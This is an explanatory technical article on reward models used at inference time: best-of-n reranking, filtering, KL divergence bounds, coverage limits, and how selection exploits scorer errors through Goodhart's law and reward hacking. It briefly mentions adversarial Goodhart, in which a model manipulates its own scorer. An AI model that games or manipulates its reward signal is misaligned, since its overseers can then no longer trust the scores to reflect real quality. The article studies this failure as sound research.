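# Using reward models at inference time to rerank, filter and flag language model outputs

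## What a reward model is and what it can do outside training

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's output and returns a score for that output. Developers build most reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a fine-tuning procedure that adjusts a language model's weights until its outputs score well. The same network can also run at inference time, when someone uses the finished language model. It can then rank several candidate outputs, withhold an output with a low score, or flag an output for attention. These uses do not change the weights of the base model, the language model that produces the outputs.

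### From comparisons to a score

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats, until it draws a special end-of-sequence token or runs out of room. The probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

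$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Because sampling is random, the same prompt gives different outputs on different runs, and some are better than others. Selecting outputs by score depends on this variation.

To learn which outputs people prefer, developers show annotators two outputs for the same prompt and ask them to choose the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. Asked who South Africa's president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the annotator preferred that answer. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to write.

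The votes are noisy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). On a subset of these, the paid labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. One hard case was a post by a bride anxious about dress shopping. Four labelers chose a summary that covered more of the post but got a detail wrong, and three chose an accurate summary that missed the point.

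The usual way to turn such votes into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that, as Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recall, came out of the study of matches between players. Each player has a hidden strength, and the chance that one beats another is the first player's share of their combined strength. If the strength of an output is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

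$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two scores are 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people will prefer the first output 73% of the time. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gives the same conversion for its reward model and compares the model's scores to Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players.

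Training compares the prediction with the vote. For a chosen output $y_c$ and a rejected output $y_r$ the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the labeler chose the output with score 2.0, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31. If the labeler chose the other one, the loss is 1.31, and the training software changes the weights to raise the chosen output's score relative to the other's. When the chosen output scores 3 points higher, the loss is only 0.05, so pairs that the model already scores this far apart in the right order have little further effect. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this loss from maximum likelihood, which defines the best weights as those that make the labelers' actual choices most probable.

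The formula rests on assumptions that often fail in practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, one number captures them, only the difference between scores matters, and it makes no difference which annotator does the comparing. For the bride's post, a labeler who cares most about accuracy and one who cares most about coverage have different rankings, and a single score has to be a compromise between the two.

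### Why the score has no natural zero

Adding 5 to both scores in the example makes them 7.0 and 6.0. The difference is still 1, so the prediction is still 73% and the loss does not change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. Annotators only compare outputs for the same prompt, so a scorer $r(x,y)$ and a shifted scorer $r(x,y) + c(x)$ fit the votes equally well for any function $c$. If an answer about tax law scores 2.0 and a poem scores 1.0, that is therefore no evidence that the answer is better.

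Developers set the zero point of a reward model's scores by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each reward model's scores so that outputs from their starting model averaged 0. Both conventions set an average across many prompts, so the average score for any single prompt can still be above or below 0.

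This does not affect ranking, because $c(x)$ is the same for every candidate and drops out. The simplest form of ranking, best-of-n, draws $n$ outputs for one prompt, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues observe that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the result unchanged. Sun and Shen conclude that a reward model only needs to get the order right. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) adds that if quality can be observed only through comparisons, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering. The paper also points out that a scorer can make no pairwise errors even when its scores are arbitrarily far from the true ones.

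A threshold is harder, since a rule such as "release anything above 0" needs the absolute level that comparisons leave out. A vote records that one output beat another, and both may have been bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, accordingly warn that best-of-n may return merely the least bad of its candidates. They propose to change the labels, so that annotators can also reject every candidate. The reject option gets a score of 0 by definition, and an output's score becomes

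$$R(x,y) = \log P(\text{choose } y) - \log P(\text{reject all})$$

A positive score now means that a labeler is more likely to accept the output than to reject every option. The standard for acceptance can vary by prompt, and may be stricter for a factual question than for a story. Rho and Lee tested the idea on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier with added random noise in place of human labelers. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how consistently human labelers would separate acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones.

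### Kinds of scorer

The most common design puts a scalar head on a language model. Developers take a pretrained model and replace its final layer, which converts the model's internal state into token probabilities, with a linear layer that has a single output. The prompt and the output to be scored go through the network together. The internal state at the last token is a vector, with 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B, and the new layer computes the score as a weighted sum of those entries. The network generates no text, so scoring takes one pass and little compute. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes such models as often strong on material like their training data, though their scores do not show why one response is better than another. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of them lose accuracy when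 the subject, difficulty or format of the outputs changes. Related designs score each token or each step in a chain of reasoning.

A generative judge writes an assessment, and a program then extracts the verdict from the text. The simplest version, known as LLM-as-a-judge, is an off-the-shelf language model with instructions. An early and widely copied prompt, written for the chatbot test MT-Bench, instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to disregard the order and length of the answers. The judge must briefly explain its comparison, then end with a fixed code for the first answer, the second or a tie. Other judges are trained specifically for the task. A person can check the written assessment, but generating one for every candidate takes much longer than one pass through a scalar model.

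Sources disagree on whether the extra writing improves accuracy. Lambert's textbook reports that generative judges score lower than ordinary reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Liu and colleagues find that generative judges typically do better than scalar models in some reasoning tasks, especially at picking the best of several solutions. Both findings can be right, because Liu and colleagues compare judges and scalar models built on the same language model, on tasks such as mathematics, where working through a solution can expose an error.

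The last design is a classifier that answers a yes-or-no question about an output, such as whether the answer is correct or whether the output breaks a written rule. The prompt contains the output and the question, and the score is the probability that the language model assigns to "Yes" as its next token. This can be normalized by dividing it by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts this design as a generative model because it uses ordinary next-token prediction, and some versions write out a check of the solution before producing the score. The score can serve as an absolute level for a threshold only if the scorer is well calibrated, meaning that about three quarters of the outputs with a score of 0.75 are good.

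### Reranking, filtering and flagging

| Use | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Rerank | A prompt and several outputs | The outputs in order of score; best-of-n keeps only the first |
| Filter | A prompt, one output and a threshold | The output if its score passes; otherwise a new attempt, a refusal or nothing |
| Flag | A prompt, one output and often a written rule | The output as it was, with a mark for a person or another program |

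Reranking takes very little code. Hugging Face's *Best of N sampling*, a documentation page for its open-source training library, describes a component that needs a language model and any function that turns texts into scores. By default, the component generates four outputs per prompt and returns the highest-scoring one. Hugging Face has since marked it for removal. A reranker always returns an output, even when every candidate is poor. It can also use a judge that picks the better of two outputs without scoring them, because repeated comparisons produce a ranking.

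Filtering and flagging judge each output on its own, so the score must be meaningful without comparison to other outputs. A miss is a bad output that the scorer lets through, which papers on checking mathematical answers call a false positive. A false alarm is an acceptable output that the scorer rejects or flags. Raising a filter's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. A rule can also use several scores from the same output. For models that estimate correctness at every token, Lambert's textbook mentions flagging an output if the estimate drops below a threshold at any point.

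### Goodhart's law and KL divergence

In all these uses, the reward model's score is a proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to measure is the true reward. Goodhart's law is the adage that, in the wording of Gao and colleagues, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Over-optimization, or reward hacking, means selecting so hard for the proxy reward that the true reward stops rising or starts to fall.

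Stiennon and colleagues found several faults in their reward models that hard selection can exploit. They added "What should I do?" to the end of good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original summary only 34% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred it 75% of the time. The larger model was still biased towards length. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the improved version 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges. Such faults matter little in a single random output, but choosing the highest-scoring of many outputs tends to favor those that exploit them. As the team fine-tuned a language model more strongly against an early reward model, labelers at first liked the summaries better and then liked them less,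 until higher scores went with summaries that labelers liked less.

Researchers commonly describe how far a procedure has moved a model's outputs by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a base model $\pi_0$ and a new distribution of outputs $\pi$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a base model gives two possible outputs with equal probability. If selection shifts the probabilities to 75% and 25%, the divergence is 0.13 nats, and if the first output always wins, it is 0.69. A divergence of zero means that the probabilities have not changed. In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a multiple of the log ratio from the reward to keep the fine-tuned model near its starting point. For best-of-n,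 a short formula gives the divergence as a function of $n$ alone.

### Early history

Reward models of this type grew out of work on learning to rank, which orders search results by what users prefer. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs mainly for reinforcement learning, but they also used best-of-n to test metrics. In this test, they drew up to 2,048 summaries from a model, kept the one that scored highest on the metric, and checked whether people liked it. Selection by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, peaked sooner and at a much lower quality than selection by reward model. The team called best-of-n an inefficient way to optimize, but at the same average reward, labelers judged its summaries about as good as those from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had taken about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

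A year later, Nakano and colleagues, also at OpenAI, made reranking part of their finished system. They trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser, first by imitating human demonstrations. They then fitted a reward model to about 16,000 comparisons and used it both for reinforcement learning and to choose among 4, 16 or 64 answers. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. They preferred an answer from the model trained with reinforcement learning to one from the imitation-trained model 58% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning to reranking gained little over reranking alone.

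The comparison did not use equal compute, since best-of-64 generates 64 answers to every question. Nakano and colleagues also suggest that repeated attempts helped by letting the system visit many more websites and then evaluate what it had found. They add that the reward model was trained mostly on outputs from imitation-trained and reranked models, which may have made it harder for reranking to exploit. They left reinforcement learning out of their main evaluations, and people preferred the largest reranked model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

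## Best-of-n reranking step by step

### The algorithm

Best-of-n needs a prompt $x$, a base model, a reward model $r$ and a number of samples $n$. It has three steps:

1. Draw $n$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from the base model, independently and with the same settings.
2. Compute the score $r(x, y_i)$ of each output.
3. Return the output with the highest score, breaking any tie at random.

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and $n$ is 4.

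| Candidate | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wash it as soon as you can. | 0.5 |
| B | Blot the stain, then soak the shirt in cold water with detergent. | 2.0 |
| C | Pour white wine on it and let it dry. | −0.5 |
| D | Cover the stain with salt, then rinse it in cold water. | 1.0 |

The program returns B and discards the rest. The four scores average 0.75, so B scores 1.25 points higher than a typical draw. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people should prefer B to D 73% of the time and B to C 92% of the time.

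A setting called temperature controls how much the candidates vary. At a temperature of zero the model always takes the most probable next token, so all $n$ outputs are the same and reranking changes nothing. Nakano and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 for their reranked answers, a value they had tuned with human evaluations.

### Which output wins

The behavior of best-of-n is easiest to see in percentiles. Let the percentile $u$ of an output be the probability that a fresh sample from the base model scores no higher. If there are no ties, and no single output has more than a tiny probability, a random sample is equally likely to land at any percentile between 0 and 1. The winner's percentile is below some level $\tau$ only if all $n$ samples are below it, so

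$$P(u_{\text{winner}} \le \tau) = \tau^n, \qquad \text{with density } n\tau^{n-1}$$

With four samples, the winner comes from the bottom half about 6% of the time and from the top tenth 34% of the time. The chance that it comes from the top tenth rises to 81% with 16 samples and 99.9% with 64.

A real language model has a finite list of possible outputs, and each one takes up a range of percentiles as wide as its probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-n returns a particular output $y$:

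$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

Here $F(y)$ is the probability that a fresh sample scores at most as high as $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. One toy model has three possible outputs, with probabilities of 30% for the worst, 60% for the middle one and 10% for the best. Best-of-4 returns the worst output 0.8% of the time ($0.3^4$), the middle one 64.8% ($0.9^4 - 0.3^4$) and the best one 34.4% ($1 - 0.9^4$). This makes the best output 3.4 times as likely. Best-of-4 can make an output at most four times as likely, because the density $n\tau^{n-1}$ never exceeds $n$. Developers who train a model to imitate best-of-n use the same formula as their target.

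### How often the winner beats a fresh sample

Draw $n + 1$ outputs, put $n$ of them into best-of-n and set the last one aside as the opponent. Without ties, each of the $n + 1$ outputs is equally likely to have the highest score. The opponent therefore wins with probability $1/(n+1)$, and the best-of-n output wins with probability

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The win rate is 80% for $n = 4$ and 98.5% for $n = 64$. Beirami and colleagues prove that ties, counted as half a win, can only lower this rate.

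These wins are on the proxy reward and are a poor guide to what people will prefer. In Nakano and colleagues' human comparisons, best-of-64 won only 68% of the time, compared with 98.5% on the proxy. Part of the gap would remain even if the scorer were perfect, because any higher score counts as a full win on the proxy, however small the margin, whereas labelers often disagree about two answers of similar quality. In the wine example, B scores higher than D, but under the Bradley-Terry formula D would still get 27% of the votes. The rest of the gap comes from errors in the scorer, and at large $n$ these can make the true reward fall while the proxy win rate keeps rising.

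### How far selection moves the outputs

The density also gives the KL divergence from the base model. At percentile $u$, best-of-n multiplies the base model's density by $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winners gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1} \log\left(nu^{n-1}\right) du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u \, du$$

The last integral equals $-1/n$, which leaves

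$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| $n$ | Win rate on the proxy | KL divergence by the formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 |

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 blog post, explains why the divergence is close to $\log n$. Best-of-n is similar to sampling from the top $1/n$ of the distribution, and a procedure that always sampled from there would have a divergence of exactly $\log n$. For large $n$, however, about 37% of best-of-n winners fall outside the top $1/n$ because none of the $n$ samples landed there, which lowers the divergence by almost one nat.

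The formula does not include the scores. A scorer that gave each text an arbitrary fixed number would produce the same divergence as an excellent one, so the divergence measures how much selection has taken place, not whether the outputs improved. It also grows slowly with n, and Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Stiennon and colleagues stated the formula in a footnote in 2020, and for several years other researchers used it as if it were exact. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), for example, uses it to calculate 3.17 nats for best-of-64. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is in general an upper bound. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which studies a rule that does not always return the top candidate, cites a second proof of the same bound.

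The formula overstates the divergence because a single output can cover a range of percentiles. In the model with three outputs, the middle output covers every percentile from 0.3 to 0.9. When it wins, the winning percentile tends to be near the top of that range. The integral counts this shift as divergence, although the user receives the same text wherever in the range the winner fell. For best-of-4, the true divergence in this example is 0.45 nats, while the formula gives 0.64.

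The gap can be much larger. Beirami and colleagues also consider a model that produces a good output or a bad one with equal probability. Best-of-n returns the good one with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, which soon approaches 1, so increasing $n$ further barely changes the output distribution. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91 at $n = 1{,}000$ and keeps growing. The win rate also levels off, at 75%, because half of all fresh samples are the same good output and tie with the winner.

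The formula's accuracy depends on how often the same text is drawn more than once. Let $\varepsilon$ be the base model's probability of the selected output. The formula is accurate when $n\varepsilon$ is far below 1, and the gap between it and the true divergence is large when $n\varepsilon$ is far above 1. If a model chooses evenly among $L$ outputs, the true divergence levels off at around $n = L$. The formula is usually accurate for long answers, since the chance of drawing the same 300-word essay twice is negligible, but it is less reliable for short factual answers. With the language model Gemma 2 9B and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at about 20 samples. Their scorer in that test was the model's own log-probability, which favors common outputs and so encourages repeats, but they saw a similar pattern when they rewarded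 short answers instead. They chose their four prompts by hand, so the test shows that the gap occurs in a real model but not how common it is.

They propose a better estimate, which needs only $n$ and the base model's probability of the output that won:

$$d_n(\varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)^n\left(\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\right) + \left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

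When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, this estimate reduces to the old formula, and when $n$ is very large, it approaches $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is $\log 2$ for the model with two outputs. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate is still an upper bound on average. They have no proof, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. Studies that plotted reward against the old formula overstated how far best-of-n had moved the outputs, so best-of-n gained at least as much reward per nat as they reported.

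Among distributions with the same KL divergence from the original model, the one with the highest average score multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales the total to 1, where $\beta$ sets how strongly it favors high scores. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show when best-of-n produces exactly this distribution. For a single draw without ties, it does so only if scores have an upper limit and become exponentially rarer below it, which is not true of normally distributed scores. The two distributions also converge for very long outputs whose score is a sum of local scores, but only if $n$ grows exponentially with length. At a KL divergence of 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer would need about 22,000 samples.

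In practice, it may matter little whether best-of-n exactly matches the distribution with the highest win rate for its divergence. In the model with three outputs, Beirami and colleagues found that the two distributions could be very different yet have almost the same win rate at the same divergence.

### Diminishing returns

The win rate shows how often selection helps but not by how much. For that, one needs to know how the scores are spread out. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the expected highest score among $n$ samples, in standard deviations above the mean, is

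$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, n \, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{n-1} \, dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability of a value below $z$. This is the density $n\tau^{n-1}$ again, converted from percentiles to scores.

| $n$ | Expected highest score (standard deviations above the mean) | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
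| 16 | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.90 |

The first three extra samples raise the expected maximum by more than one standard deviation. Going from 16 samples to 64 raises it by a little over half a standard deviation, and going from 64 to 1,000 raises it by less than the first three extra samples did. For large $n$, the expected maximum grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$.

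The gain also depends on how much the candidates' scores vary. If the scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 1 point, best-of-16 gains 1.77 points on average, but if the standard deviation is 0.2, it gains only 0.35. Real scores are not exactly normal. A score that is a probability cannot rise above 1, so its gains stop at a smaller n than in the table, while scores with a long upper tail keep rising at larger n.

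Nakano and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared using a fixed amount of inference compute for more samples with using it for a larger model. Some reranking was generally an efficient use of compute, but too much was not. The efficient combinations they chose were 4 samples for a model with 760 million parameters, 16 for one with 13 billion and 64 for one with 175 billion. OpenAI adds that even best-of-4 made people significantly more likely to prefer the model's outputs.

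### The coverage limit

A reranker can only return something that the base model has produced. Coverage is how much probability the base model gives to good outputs. If a good output appears with probability $p$ on each draw, the chance that all $n$ samples are bad is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of having at least one good candidate is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each independent sample has probability $p$ of being good, the chance that at least one of $n$ samples is good is $1-(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 5%, this is 19% with 4 samples, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. When $p$ is 0.1%, it is only 6% with 64 samples, and reaching 95% takes about $3/p$, or 3,000, samples. If $p$ is zero, more samples don't help. A perfect scorer would pick a good output whenever the samples contain one, so these percentages are upper limits on how often best-of-n can return a good output.

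In one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, the best of five possible outputs has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. With 100 samples, best-of-n almost always returns the best of the four common outputs. The true divergence is then about 1.4 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. The true value hardly changes until $n$ approaches 10,000 and the rare output starts to appear.

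The coverage formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using an average success rate in it gives an answer that is too high. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and never solves another, so its average success rate is 25%. For four samples, the formula with $p = 0.25$ gives 68%. But the first problem has a 94% chance of a correct sample and the second has none, so the average is 47%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that using the average always overestimates coverage when success rates differ between problems. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of problems without a correct sample shrinks as a power of $n$, far more slowly than the exponential $(1-p)^n$.

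The error can be large in practice. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and counted the problems with at least one correct sample. On a set of competitive programming problems, the share solved by the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. It would have reached 86% if every problem had had the same 0.02% success rate. The Pythia models solved none of these problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem, and Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code.

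The scorer also has to pick out a good candidate when there is one. If a program can check the answers, it can identify any correct sample. A 2024 coding model solved 15.9% of a set of real software issues on its first attempt and 56% within 250 attempts, as judged by the projects' own tests. Brown and colleagues also tried competition mathematics, where they had no such program to choose an answer. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with a correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then chose answers with a reward model or by taking the most common answer, and the largest improvement in accuracy from either method was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Most of the problems that best-of-n got wrong had a correct answer among the samples.

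### Measuring every value of $n$ from one pool

To choose $n$, a developer needs to know how good the selected outputs are at different values, using a measure other than the score that selected them. Nakano and colleagues draw one pool of $N$ samples per prompt and calculate which output best-of-n would select from every possible subset of size $n$. This is much less wasteful than running best-of-n many times at each $n$ and averaging the results, since every trial of best-of-64 uses 64 samples and yields a single output to judge.

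They sort the pool by proxy score, from the lowest, $S_1$, to the highest, $S_N$. Sample $S_i$ wins a subset of size $n$ only if the other $n-1$ members all rank below it, and there are $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ such subsets out of $\binom{N}{n}$ in total. If $v(S_i)$ is the quality of the sample by the second measure, the estimate for best-of-n is

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}} \, v(S_i)$$

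Each subset has the same distribution as $n$ independent draws, so the average over all subsets is unbiased. The four answers about the wine stain can serve as a small pool. Suppose a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, has also scored them.

| Answer, from lowest proxy score | Proxy score | Second score | Weight, $n=1$ | Weight, $n=2$ | Weight, $n=3$ | Weight, $n=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
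| C | −0.5 | −0.4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |

The four outputs form six possible pairs. B wins the three that include it, D wins two and A wins one, which gives the weights for $n = 2$. The estimated second score is 0.60 for a single sample, 1.03 for best-of-2, 1.20 for best-of-3 and 1.40 for best-of-4. The best-of-4 estimate depends on only one output, so estimates are noisiest when $n$ is close to the size of the pool. A real evaluation also averages over many prompts.

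Brown and colleagues use a version of the same idea for answers that are simply right or wrong. If $C$ of the $N$ samples are correct, the chance that a random subset of size $n$ contains at least one of them is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-C}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

With 5 correct samples in a pool of 100, the estimated coverage for 10 samples is 41.6%. Putting the observed 5% rate into the coverage formula gives 40.1%, and this method underestimates coverage on average.

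Gao and colleagues made their best-of-n measurements with an estimator from Nakano and colleagues' web-browsing experiments. In those experiments, the estimator combined with a second reward model predicted human preferences well up to $n = 64$. Nakano and colleagues expected this method to overestimate human preferences at large enough $n$, because strong selection on the first reward model would eventually exploit errors in the second one too.

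## What more samples do when the scorer is imperfect

### Independent noise

Suppose the true reward of a model's outputs is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing that output raises the expected score by $1.77 \times 1.41 = 2.50$. True reward and error contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so each accounts for half of this gain, and the expected true reward rises by 1.25.

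| $n$ | Proxy gain | True gain | True gain with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The errors average zero over all outputs, but the error in the winner's score averages 1.25 at $n = 16$, because a positive error makes an output more likely to win. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid typically overestimates the item's value, so the winner overpays.

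Noise of this kind slows the gain but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues prove that, when both means are zero, the expected true reward $X$ of an output with proxy score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

where $Z$ is the error. This is a rising straight line. With equal variances its slope is one half, and if the error has three times the variance of the true reward, the slope is one quarter. More samples raise the winner's score, and the true reward rises with it at any $n$. The price is paid in samples: in the example, the noisy scorer needs nearly 100 of them to match a perfect scorer with 16.

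Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, a term from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. The same paper considers this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since one can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a score. In best-of-n, the discount only corrects the forecast of the chosen output's quality, because halving every score, for example, leaves the same output on top.

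### Errors that reverse the gain

Let $g(u)$ be the average true reward of outputs at percentile $u$ of the proxy score. The winner's percentile has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the expected true reward of best-of-n is

$$\int_0^1 g(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As $n$ grows, this density shifts towards $u = 1$. If $g$ increases over the whole range of $u$, the true reward increases with $n$. It can fall as $n$ grows only if $g$ decreases somewhere, and at large $n$ only the values of $g$ near $u = 1$ matter.

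Suppose a scorer is perfect except that it overrates one output in 1,000. These outputs have a true reward of −1 but score higher than all the others. Best-of-n returns one of them whenever the samples include any.

| $n$ | Chance that the winner exploits the fault | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.72 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.14 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.17 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.56 |

This scorer misorders fewer than one in 500 random pairs of outputs. The noisy scorer misorders a quarter of them, yet its true gain at $n = 1{,}000$ is four times as large. Accuracy on random pairs is therefore a weak guide to how well a scorer performs under heavy selection.

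In the taxonomy this is extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes the outputs into a region where the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the scorer may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. In causal Goodhart, the scorer relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so selecting for length yields long answers that are no more informative. Adversarial Goodhart requires a model that manipulates its scorer, and Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do that.

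Errors unrelated to quality can also undo the gain if they have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. If two outputs with true rewards of 2 and 0 receive the same proxy score $s$, the good one has an error of $s - 2$ and the mediocre one an error of $s$. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the smaller error is $e^{2s-2}$ times as likely, which is about 3,000 times at a score of 5 and 66 million times at a score of 10. With exponential errors of mean 1, the ratio is 7.4 at any score above 2. If the density of the errors falls as the fourth power of their size, the ratio is 7.7 at a score of 5, 2.4 at 10 and 1.2 at 50, so a very high score is almost no evidence of quality.

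El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of stronger selection depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed. Under normal errors, the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers fades extremely slowly. Under exponential errors and a bounded true reward, quality reaches a plateau. Under power-law errors, the correlation can turn negative, so that further selection lowers quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the error is independent and its tail is heavy enough, the expected true reward of outputs above a rising score threshold returns to the base model's average, so selection eventually gives no improvement.

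Heavy tails are probably not the main problem with existing reward models. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 outputs of a Llama chat model with the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the scores were close to normally distributed. Even for heavier tails, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the worst failure possible in reinforcement learning, in which the proxy reward grows without limit while the KL divergence from the original model stays near zero.

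Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the error depends on quality. In one of their examples, true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. The noise has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality. Even so, the highest scores come almost entirely from outputs near the mean with large positive errors, and as the score threshold rises, the expected true reward of the outputs above it returns to zero.

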